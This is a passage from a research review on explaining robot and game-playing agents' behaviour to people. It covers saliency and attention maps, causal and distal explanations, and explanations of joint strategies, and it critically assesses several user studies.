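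Telling people the weights might be simpler. "I will go up to three steps out of my way to avoid a square of mud" takes a few seconds to read and covers every detour round a single square. Lee and colleagues argue that people may struggle to work out the best behaviour from numbers, especially when there are many features or a feature is hard to define, such as the aggressiveness of a driver. They cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan suggesting that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. But Lee and colleagues' own experiments didn't include a group that received the weights, so the results don't show whether demonstrations teach a simple policy any better than a sentence would.

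A robot that learned by copying people may not have a reward function to teach. Researchers could still find reward weights that fit most of its behaviour and choose demonstrations to convey them. But because the policy was not derived from those weights, a person could infer them perfectly and still mispredict the robot wherever the fit was poor.

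## Saliency and attention maps of what the robot looks at

A saliency map marks the parts of a robot's input that most affected one action, usually as bright colours laid over the camera image. The camera takes in the whole scene, so the map doesn't literally show where the robot is looking, though people often describe it that way. To make one, researchers can cover part of the image and measure how much the action changes, or they can read the weights the network gives each part.

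### Covering part of the image

Suppose the assembly arm's camera image has four patches, which show the assembler's hand, a bracket in the gripper, the parts tray and a wall. Given the whole image, the network assigns waiting a probability of 0.80, so the arm waits. We then cover one patch at a time with plain grey and run the network again. The probabilities are invented.

| Covered patch | Wait | Hold out the part | Fetch a part | Change in "wait" |
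|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| Hand | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Bracket | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Tray | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Wall | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The last column is the saliency map, bright over the hand and nearly dark elsewhere. The table shows that the arm would probably have held out the part if the hand had not been there, but the map shows only the size of the change. A badly trained arm might hold out the part with probability 0.80 when a hand is in its path and 0.20 when the hand is covered. Its map would be just as bright over the hand, so an assembler who saw only the two maps couldn't tell the safe arm from the dangerous one.

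Covering one patch at a time can also miss things that matter. If two hands are in the arm's path and either is enough to make it wait, covering only one changes nothing, so both stay dark on the map. The Shapley value addresses this by averaging a patch's effect over different combinations of the other patches. Here, each hand changes the probability of waiting by 0.60 when the other is covered and by 0 when the other is visible, so each scores 0.30. This method takes more computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every extra patch.

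The network's training images may not have included any with a grey square, so the action may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the hand is hidden.

### Reading the attention weights

Many recent networks, including vision-language-action models, contain attention layers. When such a layer works on an action, it scores each image patch and each word of the instruction, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

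weight of patch j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all patches and words

If we ignore the words and give the hand a score of 2, the bracket 1, and the tray and wall 0 each, their weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The layer mixes information from the patches in those proportions and passes it on. An attention map shows these weights over the image.

One run of the network produces an attention map, whereas masking needs another run for every patch. But a weight measures how much information a layer takes from a patch, and later layers may make little use of that information. The bracket has a weight of 0.22, although covering it changed the probability of waiting by only 0.05.

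### Maps added to clips of a game

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps make selected demonstrations more informative. They used game-playing software rather than a robot, training three programs to play Pacman with different rewards. One received the normal points, one received points only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

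They recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Two groups watched clips of important moments selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, and two watched clips chosen at random. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map, shown as green highlighting on the video. The researchers made the maps by relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network, layer by layer, dividing the score for the chosen action among the inputs that contributed to it.

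Participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each program's strategy and described the strategy in writing. They then chose which of two programs should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. These tasks tested participants' mental models, but participants did not have to predict a program's next move.

| Clips | Maps | Average score for naming objects | Correct choices of the better player |
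|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Better clips significantly raised scores for naming objects, with or without maps, and significantly improved the choice of player among people who saw no maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. With random clips, scores for naming objects were lower with maps than without. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement (p = 0.965), but a test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is weak evidence that the maps misled people.

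The results for the written descriptions were more encouraging. Among people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, maps raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the programs relied on the area around Pacman.

Most participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, the highlighting was spread across the screen when a program had not yet learned which information mattered, but some people thought such a program was good because it seemed to be using more information. Among the 17 participants with AI training who completed the task of choosing a player, those who saw maps did better than those who didn't, but each group had only four or five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

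Huber and colleagues also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, to check that the maps would change. The maps did change, but they reflected the final layers too weakly to distinguish properly between actions. A map for "go left" might therefore look much like one for "go right", which would make it a poor guide to the next move even for an expert.

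### Maps compared with reward bars

An experiment from autumn 2018 did ask people to predict. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports it briefly, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports it in full. The experiment also used game-playing software, which controlled a tank in a simple strategy game built for the study. At each of 14 decisions, the tank had to attack something in one of four quadrants.

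The researchers compared saliency maps with reward bars, which split the score the program predicts for an action into types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or losses from damage to a friendly city. The program takes the action whose bars add up to the highest total.

To make the maps, the researchers altered one object at a time and measured how much the expected reward changed. For example, they might turn an enemy into a friend or a large fort into a small one. This avoids the grey-square problem because the altered scene is still a normal position in the game.

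The 124 participants came to a laboratory at Oregon State University, and none had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They saw maps, bars, both or neither. At each decision, they predicted what the tank would attack before seeing what it did and any explanation, so their predictions depended on what they had learned from earlier decisions.

At the end, everyone described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four main ideas worth 25% each. People who had seen both maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. Across all four groups, reward bars significantly improved the descriptions (p = 0.012), but the benefit of maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

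People seem to have learned more about the program's aims from reward bars. Of the 46 people who said that the program was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed that it gave too much weight to avoiding the penalty for hitting its own side had also seen them. Anderson and colleagues say the maps helped people notice that the program behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed. But only 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps, and chance would often produce that split because half of all participants saw them.

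The predictions are harder to summarise because the best format changed from one decision to the next:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little for an explanation to add.
- At three decisions, people with both formats did worst and people with neither did best. One person without explanations correctly picked a target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". Someone with both formats tried to weigh several factors and chose the wrong quadrant.
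- At two decisions, the program attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group beat a random guess.
- At the three decisions involving an enemy tank, both groups with reward bars did better than both groups without them. Many people expected the program to defend a friendly city from the tank, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. None of its six types of reward covered enemy tanks, so the bars gave people a way to work this out.

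No group clearly improved over the 14 decisions, and there is little sign that the maps helped anyone predict. People who saw only maps did report a lower mental load than people who saw the bars, by about half a standard deviation. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) had similarly found that maps highlighting whole objects were only as helpful as plain screenshots for predicting how a Pacman program would behave, though the results varied widely between situations.

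Later work has explored reward bars as an alternative to maps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS clips, asked people to rank each program's priorities, and found benefits from both.

### The missing test with a physical robot

A limited search found no study that showed saliency maps to people working with a physical robot and scored their predictions of what it would do. The closest study was *Mirror Eyes* (2025), which compared two configurations of a robot's head rather than testing a map. Participants stood across a table from the robot, asked it to do things with objects such as a ketchup bottle, and said "stop" if they noticed a mistake. The researchers caused some of the mistakes by making the robot's language model misinterpret certain objects.

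The same task would suit a saliency map well. If the map highlighted the wrong bottle, people should be able to stop the arm before it reached that bottle. The game experiments can't show whether people would stop it in time, because participants had minutes to study each decision or could pause the video.

### Attention maps in vision-language-action models

A map can only help people in this way if it is faithful. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined attention maps from two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on simulated robot tasks, without human participants. When the task was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed.

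The researchers compared the maps with the true positions of the robot and the objects in the simulator. They also blocked attention by setting the relevant weights to zero while the model produced an action, then measured how often the model still completed the task. The table gives results for ten long tasks.

| | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of image attention on the robot or target object | 63% | 59% |
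| How often the brightest patch was on the robot or target object | 63% | 96% |
| Overlap of the brightest tenth of patches with the target object | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Overlap of the brightest tenth with the robot or target object | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Success with nothing blocked | 93.5% | 58.0% |
| Success with attention to the image blocked | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Success with attention to the words blocked | 39.0% | 0.0% |

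The overlap figure is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. In an image of 256 patches, the brightest tenth is about 26 patches. If the target object covers 13 patches and five of them are among the brightest, the overlap is 5 / (26 + 13 − 5), or 0.15. Even if all 13 were among the brightest, the overlap would be only 0.5. A figure of 0.15 is therefore better than it looks, but most of the brightest patches could still be outside the target. The attention shares are difficult to judge without knowing how much of the image the robot and object fill.

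Blocking attention shows that both models need the image and that OpenVLA also needs the words. It doesn't show that the bright patches in the attention map matter more than the dim ones, because the researchers blocked the whole image at once. The model would fail without the image even if the map highlighted the wrong patches.

Shi and colleagues came closer to testing the patches themselves by covering parts of the image and running the tasks again. When they replaced the target object with background colour, success fell by an average of 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. Hiding the whole robot reduced OpenVLA's success even more, by 69 points. Covering the background also reduced success. These results confirm that the target usually matters, but a robot would struggle to pick up an object it can't see, whatever its attention map looked like. A more direct test would cover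 the brightest patches, then the same number of dim ones, and compare how much success falls.

### Running the task again

The masking method measures the immediate change in an action, which can be a poor guide to how much an input matters over a whole task. For example, blurring a camera image might move the gripper only one centimetre to the side, but the gripper could then close beside the handle and the robot could fail. Masking another input might cause a large swerve that the robot corrects a second later.

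Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure an input's importance by replacing it and running the rest of the task again. This produces a counterfactual trajectory, the course the robot would have taken without that input. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, on 30 simulated tasks, each divided into three to six phases. In each phase they considered four inputs: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's reading of its own position, and the instruction. Their method gives every combination of phase and input a Shapley value based on final task success. It produces a ranking of inputs rather than a saliency map because it doesn't divide the image into regions.

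To check the ranking, they replaced the highest-ranked inputs and measured how much the robot's success dropped. If the ranking is faithful, the drop should be large.

| How the inputs were ranked | Loss score (higher is more faithful) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from running the task again | 0.810 |
| Replacing one input at a time and running the task again | 0.780 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 |
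| Random order | 0.278 |

Immediate change did much better than random order but clearly worse than the Shapley values. The top two rows did not clearly differ, so on this test most of the gain seems to come from running the task again rather than from trying many combinations. The Shapley ranking was better at finding a few inputs that could restore some success when everything else was replaced, although no method restored much.

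In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases. On tasks about spatial relations, for example, the wrist camera mattered most near the start, and the robot's sense of its own position mattered more later. Averaging each input's importance over the whole task would hide these changes.

Kim and Park's method is far too slow to give a co-worker live information. It tries 128 random orders of the inputs, so a task with five phases and four inputs needs 2,688 simulated runs. It also starts from a successful run, and has not yet been tested on a physical robot or on failures, which a co-worker would most want explained.

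### Knowing where but not what

The main objection to saliency maps is that even a perfectly faithful one doesn't show how the robot will respond to what it looks at. An assembler who knows that a robot's action depends on a hand still doesn't know whether the robot will stop for the hand or reach towards it. They have to guess, probably using common sense, which they could have done without the map. This would explain why maps helped some people describe what the Pacman programs relied on but didn't help them choose the better player.

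Researchers often interpret saliency maps without testing their interpretations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) reviewed 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing programs. Of these claims, 87% proposed what the program had learned, but researchers supported only three of the 46 with further experimental evidence.

One approach is to choose highlights based on what an observer will conclude from them. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), a simulated agent travelling through tunnels highlights the cells that earn it rewards and the obstacles in its way. It leaves out cells of other colours because highlighting them would suggest a different policy. So far the observer is also software, not a person. Highlights chosen to communicate a policy also may not mark what affected a particular action.

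One argument for ordinary saliency maps is that they are most useful when common sense is wrong. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Greydanus and others added "hint pixels" to a game's screen so that a program could learn to rely on them instead of playing properly. Saliency maps helped people without AI expertise spot the programs that relied on the hints. In a factory, a map might show that an arm finds the right bin by a sticker on its front. An assembler who saw that could predict trouble when someone moves the sticker, without knowing anything else about the policy. A robot that depends on seeing its own arm, as OpenVLA seems to, may fail when a person leans in and blocks the camera.

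A map that looks right is much weaker evidence than one that looks wrong. When Shi and colleagues changed the object named in an instruction, the models did not reliably switch to the new one. A robot with this fault could reach for the moka pot even when told to pick up the frying pan, yet its attention map would look right whenever someone asked for the moka pot.

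## Causal explanations that answer "why" and "why not"

A saliency map can show an assembler that a robot arm responds to a sticker, but the assembler still has to guess what the arm would do if there were no sticker. A causal explanation should include that information. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) generated causal explanations for a game-playing agent that had learned by trial and error, then tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the agent would do.

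### A graph whose links are actions

The method needs a graph of causes and effects. Each node is a variable that describes the agent's situation, and each link is named after an action. A link called "drive" from battery charge to location means that when the robot drives, its new location depends on its battery charge. Every path through the graph ends at a variable that the agent is rewarded for.

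The links for an invented warehouse robot might look like this:

| Action | The result depends on | The action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Whether a charger is free | Battery charge |
| Drive to the far aisle | Battery charge | Location |
| Pick up | Location | Goods on board |
| Deliver | Goods on board | Orders filled (earns reward) |

Each row also has a structural equation that calculates the result. Driving uses 10% of the battery per kilometre and the round trip is six kilometres, so the robot needs at least a 60% charge. It has 30% and is charging.

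To answer "Why are you charging?", the method starts with the variable that charging changes and follows the causal links to the reward: battery charge, location, goods on board, orders filled. Longer chains would overwhelm a listener, so the method keeps only the first variable, the one just before the reward, and the reward. The resulting answer is "I am charging to have more battery, because I need goods on board to fill more orders."

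"Why aren't you driving to the far aisle?" requires a comparison:

1. Follow the chain for driving, which runs from location to goods on board to orders filled.
2. Use the equations to find a state in which the robot would have chosen to drive. Here, that is the present state with the battery at 60%.
3. Compare the two chains and keep only what differs between the two states, which is a charge of 30% against 60%.
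4. Put the difference and the goal into a template.

The robot answers a "why not" question by saying, "I am not driving to the far aisle because my battery is at 30% and I need 60%. Charging will let me fill more orders."

Madumal and colleagues give an example from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. Their agent built a supply depot, and the explanation had to cover why it hadn't built a barracks. The method compared the one depot the agent had with the three it aimed to have before building a barracks, but the published answer gives only the goal of having more depots. Similarly, a warehouse worker told only that a robot needed "more battery" couldn't predict whether it would leave the charger at 50% or 70%.

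### Predictions and ratings in the first experiment

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five short clips of the simulated agent. People in the causal group could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action, and received a sentence with the relevant part of the graph. Another group saw a version of the graph with more detailed actions. A third received sentences and diagrams that named only a variable the action was likely to increase, and a fourth received no explanations.

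Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| Causal, with detailed actions | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |

The number of correct predictions is a better guide than the score, because participants hardly ever answered "I don't know". Someone who gave that answer every time would score 8, which makes the group without explanations look very poor by comparison.

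The causal group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). Its advantage over no explanation was about 0.9 standard deviations, as estimated from the published confidence intervals. The comparison with the relevant-variable group is more informative because those participants also had sentences and diagrams to study. The group that saw the version with detailed actions did not differ significantly from any other.

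In four of the eight clips, the agent's behaviour followed a chain participants had already seen, but with different values. The other four required them to combine chains. Participants did only slightly worse on the new combinations, which suggests they had learned more than a fixed routine.

The causal explanations that led to better predictions also received better ratings, but only for some qualities. On five-point scales, people rated them 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but not significantly higher for helping them understand the agent. Compared with no explanation, the causal explanations were rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail. Trust did not differ significantly, even on the item about how predictable the agent was.

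### Naming the action that comes next

In the same group's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people first explained the StarCraft agents in their own words. Their 240 explanations often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible. For example, an agent built a barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

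A distal explanation names a later action that the current one makes possible. A warehouse robot would say, "My battery is below 60%, so I am charging to be able to drive to the far aisle and fill more orders." A person working in the far aisle then knows to expect the robot.

The follow-up also addresses a weakness in the original method. Structural equations describe how actions change the world, so they can show why an action was a good idea but not why the agent chose it. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned to charge whenever the loading door is open, because during training the door happened to be open when its battery was low. The original method would still explain that the robot was charging to fill more orders. A worker who believed this would expect a robot with a 90% charge to leave the charger, and would be wrong whenever the door was open.

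The follow-up therefore trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent's choices and takes the reasons from the tree. A separate neural network predicts the later action. For the StarCraft agent, the tree correctly predicted 97.4% of actions, compared with 94.7% for the best set of equations.

However, the method discards any reason that doesn't lie on the chain from the action to the reward. The tree might well show that the robot responds to the door, but the filter would delete the door because it plays no part in filling orders. This makes the answer tidier but hides a fault that a co-worker would want to know about.

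### Predicting the agent or choosing one's own move

In the second experiment, 90 people each took part in three simulated scenarios built with StarCraft II, with no explanations in one, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. They answered four questions per scenario by choosing one of three actions or "I don't know", so picking an action at random would be correct a third of the time.

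| Scenario | Question | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | What will the agent do next? | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | What will the agent do next? | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | What would you do next? | 46% | 50% | 81% |

People with distal explanations did significantly better than people without explanations in all three scenarios. The evidence that the original causal explanations helped was weaker. They helped most in the attack scenario, where the result was significant when the researchers counted individual answers (p = 0.019) but not when they compared people's scores (p = 0.056).

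Distal explanations were significantly better than causal ones only in the building scenario, where participants chose their own action instead of predicting the agent's. Knowing what the agent is working towards helps people make that choice, so the result matters for teamwork. It doesn't show that naming a later action improves prediction, and the differences in the two prediction scenarios, seven and nine percentage points, could be due to chance.

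The reasons in the distal explanations also came from a different model and could include a threshold, such as the number of soldiers the agent required before it attacked. Any of these changes might have produced the gain. A fairer test would give one group explanations that include the threshold but not the later action.

Ratings improved most in the building scenario, where performance also improved most. Distal explanations received the top mark for understanding in 42% of ratings there, compared with 19% for causal explanations. In the rescue scenario, no rating differed significantly between the two types of explanation.

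### A robot in a group conversation

Both StarCraft experiments tested software agents, whereas *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) explained the behaviour of a physical robot, which participants saw only on video. The robot talks with two people and decides whom to address and what kind of remark to make. A "flat" neural network makes both choices at once, while a "hierarchical" one decides in steps, such as whether to address one person or everyone, whether to start a topic or respond, and whether to ask a question.

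The explanations come from decision trees, not a causal graph. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, a language model (here GPT-5.4) describes the path through a tree. The flat network has one tree, and the hierarchical network has one for each step.

Twenty people completed the online study. In the inference task, they watched clips that stopped just before the robot spoke, then read an explanation of what it was about to do. Nigro and colleagues had hidden whom the robot would address and what type of remark it would make, and participants had to predict both. In a separate task, participants made the same kind of prediction without an explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation. The paper doesn't give the scores, so readers can't judge how close they were or how far they exceeded guessing.

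The inference task should have favoured the explanations, because each one was about the decision that people had to infer. But each person saw only two clips with each type of explanation, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Everyone had also read six explanations in an earlier task, which may have helped them even when no explanation was shown. Nigro and colleagues suggest that several remarks were often plausible at once. Their networks had the same difficulty, and the best one matched the robot's choice 64% of the time on recorded conversations in a shopping mall.

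When people saw both explanations side by side, they chose the hierarchical one in 45 of 80 comparisons and the flat one in 23. They accepted both in seven cases and neither in five. The preference was statistically significant, but the difference in satisfaction ratings (3.59 against 3.34 out of 5) was not. These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that people rated hierarchical explanations as more helpful for understanding the robot. As with the SySLLM summaries, people preferred one format but did not make better predictions with it.

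One published example also gives the robot a motive that isn't in the trees. The path through the trees tests facts such as who had spoken and how much attention each person had received, but the text adds that addressing both people "made sure that attention stayed shared". A causal chain to the reward at least ends in something the agent learned to pursue. The language model was instructed to write exactly 150 words but to use no more than two of the most relevant features, which makes padding likely.

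Nigro and colleagues propose contrastive explanations as a next step. These would suit a conversational robot, since a listener often wants to know why the robot spoke to someone else instead of them.

### Where the graph comes from

Researchers drew the graphs for both StarCraft experiments by hand, and the software learned only the equations, from recordings of the agent's play. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can easily specify which variable affects which, and can check their assumptions against the data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, points out that drawing the graphs by hand was feasible partly because the researchers had reduced the game to four actions and nine variables. The researchers acknowledge in the follow-up that this may become infeasible in larger domains.

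The equations can also predict poorly even when the graph is sensible. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best set of equations correctly predicted only 57% of actions. Madumal and colleagues attribute this to the walker's continuous actions, which their method can't handle accurately. A physical robot's motors also take continuous commands, so its graph would have to use named actions such as "charge" or "pick up".

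Engineers can generate much of the graph automatically if they wrote the robot's controller as a behaviour tree, a plan that checks conditions and tries actions in a set order. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) take many of the links directly from the tree. People still have to specify which variables each step reads and changes, and how those variables affect one another. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and explains that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. A carer could use that threshold to predict whether the robot will repeat a sequence.

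To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one variable at the start of a simulated run. If the robot then behaved differently, they asked why and checked whether the answers included that variable. The answers included it in all 687 such cases with randomly generated trees and all 196 with the memory exercise. The method never took longer than 1.3 seconds.

That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because a run counted as a success if any of its explanations included the right variable. For the memory exercise, the method produced almost ten explanations per question on average and as many as 37, so a carer would have to know which to believe. The researchers also gave the method a model that matched the simulator's rules, so the test shows that it finds causes when the graph is right. They did not test the explanations on people.

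If the causal graph is missing a link, the robot's answer leaves out every cause behind it. Suppose cold air drains the warehouse robot's battery, but its graph has no link from temperature to battery charge. The robot can correctly explain that it is charging because its battery is low, but it can't mention the cold. An incorrect link could be worse. If the graph wrongly connected the battery to the weight of the load, a worker might remove half the goods and find that the robot still wouldn't leave. No participants in these experiments saw explanations from a faulty graph, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone would notice the errors.

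Love and colleagues' method also assumes that the same conditions always lead to the same decision. In *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026) identify noise and uncertainty as challenges for automatic explanation. If a warehouse robot's broken gauge reads 30%, the robot might go to charge with a full battery. The explanation "My gauge reads 30%" would be faithful and tell the worker what to check, whereas "My battery is low" would be false.

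## Explaining a joint plan to a teammate during the task

A worker could predict that the warehouse robot would charge because its battery was low, without considering their own plans. When a person and a robot share a task, the robot's next action also depends on what the person does, and there may be several good ways to divide the work. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a simulated robot propose one way of working together before each game. Other researchers have tested explanations given while the person is busy, when reading takes time away from the task.

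### Two good plans and no agreement

Suppose the assembly arm and an assembler have to fix a panel to a frame, with one holding the panel while the other drives the screws. The times in this example are invented.

| | Assembler holds | Assembler drives the screws |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm holds** | Nobody fastens the panel | Finished in 40 seconds |
| **Arm drives the screws** | Finished in 50 seconds | The panel falls |

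Both plans that work are Nash equilibria, which means neither partner can improve the result by changing only their own role. The arm's policy might be to hold when the assembler drives the screws and drive them when the assembler holds. The assembler could understand this policy perfectly and still not know which role to take, because the arm does not take a role until they do.

Pandya and colleagues therefore give the joint policy a second input, the strategy z. The policy becomes a = π(s, z), where a now lists the actions of everyone on the team. The partners have to settle on the same z, which researchers call the strategy alignment problem.

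A robot can avoid the problem by adapting to whatever the person starts doing, but then an assembler who always holds the panel would never find out that swapping roles saves 10 seconds. Pandya and colleagues want the robot to be able to propose strategies as well as follow them, because people may not know all the options.

### From recorded games to a strategy in pictures

The researchers used two on-screen games. In the maze game, the person and the robot each have to collect a jewel and take it to an exit. A door blocks each jewel and opens only while someone stands on a button elsewhere, so the partners have to take turns helping each other. In the navigation game, the person and two robots have to cross the same space without colliding.

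The method turns recorded games into explanations in four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** For the maze, the researchers used recordings of pairs of people, along with a model that describes each pair's strategy as a list of numbers. For the navigation game, they ran a program that finds equilibria 500 times, from slightly different starting positions.
2. **Group them into strategies.** An algorithm called k-means puts similar runs together. A second calculation chooses the number of groups by checking whether runs are closer to their own group than to the next one. It found three strategies for the navigation game.
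3. **Find the landmarks.** A landmark is a state, or a cluster of similar states, that every run in a group passes through. One landmark in the maze has the person standing on the upper button while the robot holds the upper jewel.
4. **Add text.** The researchers wrote out the rules of the game and the positions in each landmark. They then asked ChatGPT to describe, in fewer than 15 words, what happened between one landmark and the next.

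Some landmarks belong to more than one strategy. For example, every successful maze game ends with both players at the exits, so a picture of that moment doesn't help anyone choose between strategies. For the first picture, the researchers therefore looked for a state where the strategies are about to separate. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the probabilities of the next action differ between strategies.

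Suppose there are two strategies, and at a junction the robot turns left 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. The divergence between the strategies is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76, in either direction. The method averages over all four ordered pairs of strategies, and the two that pair a strategy with itself score zero, so the junction scores 0.88. A corridor where the robot goes straight under both strategies scores zero, so the junction makes the better first picture.

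This text only has to connect two known states, which leaves less room for invention than in the language-model summaries of a single robot's policy. In the maze, the robot also followed the landmarks it had shown. Pandya and colleagues first tried a learned controller, but with one of the strategies it finished the game with only 25% of pilot participants. They replaced it with a planner that moves the robot from landmark to landmark and infers the person's strategy from their movements. The explanation was therefore a proposal, and the robot went along with the person if they chose another strategy.

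### A faster first game

Pandya and colleagues recruited 49 people, who played in person with a game controller. After exclusions for technical errors, 43 remained for each game, split into four groups of 7 to 14. The first group saw landmark pictures with text before playing. The second saw a video of the strategy that paused for 10 seconds at each landmark to show the text. The third saw the video without pauses or text, and the fourth saw no explanation.

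After the first game, the robot suggested the remaining strategies one at a time, with a game after each. Everyone then played with a new robot partner that followed a random strategy without announcing it.

| Statistically significant result | Maze | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster first game than with no explanation | Both landmark formats | All three formats |
| More strategies tried than with no explanation | Both landmark formats | All three formats |
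| Robot's suggestion followed more often | Landmark pictures, compared with plain video | None |
| Teamwork rated more fluent than with no explanation | None | All three formats |
| Faster game with the new partner | None | None |

The explanations sped up collaboration in the first game. The abstract's claim that explanations helped people collaborate more efficiently with new robot partners is true of that game, when every robot was new to them. In the final game, where the new partner gave no explanation, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.79 in the maze and 0.29 in the navigation game). Pandya and colleagues suggest that practice had made the explanations unnecessary, because the map and starting positions never changed. Nobody had to predict the robot's next move, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's mental models.

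People who received no explanations usually repeated whichever strategy the team had used first. The comparison is a little unfair to them because the robot suggested new strategies to everyone else. It shows that people will try an unfamiliar plan if a robot proposes it, but not that they would explore new strategies on their own.

The advantage of landmarks over plain video is also uncertain. In the maze, only the landmark formats improved speed over no explanation, but they also included text, which the plain video did not. Adding a caption to the video might have worked just as well. In the navigation game, the analysis of first-game times appears from the published statistics to have covered only 34 of the 43 people. The researchers probably removed the other nine as outliers, which is a lot to leave out of groups this small.

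### Choosing when to speak

A robot can also wait to explain until the person needs it. Nair and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that spreading a complex explanation over a demanding task reduces mental workload. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020), a simulated robot cook spoke when its estimate of the person's plan differed from its own plan.

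The robot stores the recipe as an And-Or graph. An "and" node lists steps that the team must complete, such as slicing an apple and putting it in the juicer, while an "or" node lists alternatives. The robot uses this graph to divide the work so that the team finishes as early as possible. If three identical jobs each take the robot 10 seconds and the person 15, the best plan gives two to the robot and one to the person. The team then finishes in 20 seconds, compared with 30 if the person did two.

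The robot then estimates what the person is trying to do from how closely their path matches the path for each job. In simplified form, the update is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−mismatch) × λⁿ

Here n is the number of times the robot has already explained that job, and λ, which is greater than 1, represents how much the person takes in from an explanation. In an example with invented values, λ = 2 and the robot expects the person to fetch a plate, but they walk towards the lettuce. Their path has a mismatch of 1.5 with the plate and 0.5 with the lettuce.

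| Event | Fetching the plate | Fetching the lettuce |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| The person walks towards the lettuce | 27% | 73% |
| The robot explains, and the person's next movement fits both jobs equally well | 42% | 58% |

If the robot speaks whenever the probability of the expected job falls below 30%, it speaks after the second row. It tells the person its current goal and action, as well as the goal and action it expects of them, and shows pictures of the kitchen before and after the action. If the person fetches the lettuce anyway, the robot makes a new plan around that.

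The plate's probability rises in the last row, even though the person has done nothing to suggest that they are fetching it, because the formula assumes that they took in the explanation. This stops the robot from repeating itself, but it could also keep the robot quiet when someone hasn't understood.

Gao and colleagues tested the method with university students in a cooking video game, where the team had to make two orders of apple juice. For one group, the robot used the estimate to decide when to explain. For another, it explained after the person had taken no action for 9.3 seconds, a limit taken from a pilot study in which people asked for help when they were stuck. For the third, it never explained. The analysis covered 10, 10 and 7 people in these groups, respectively.

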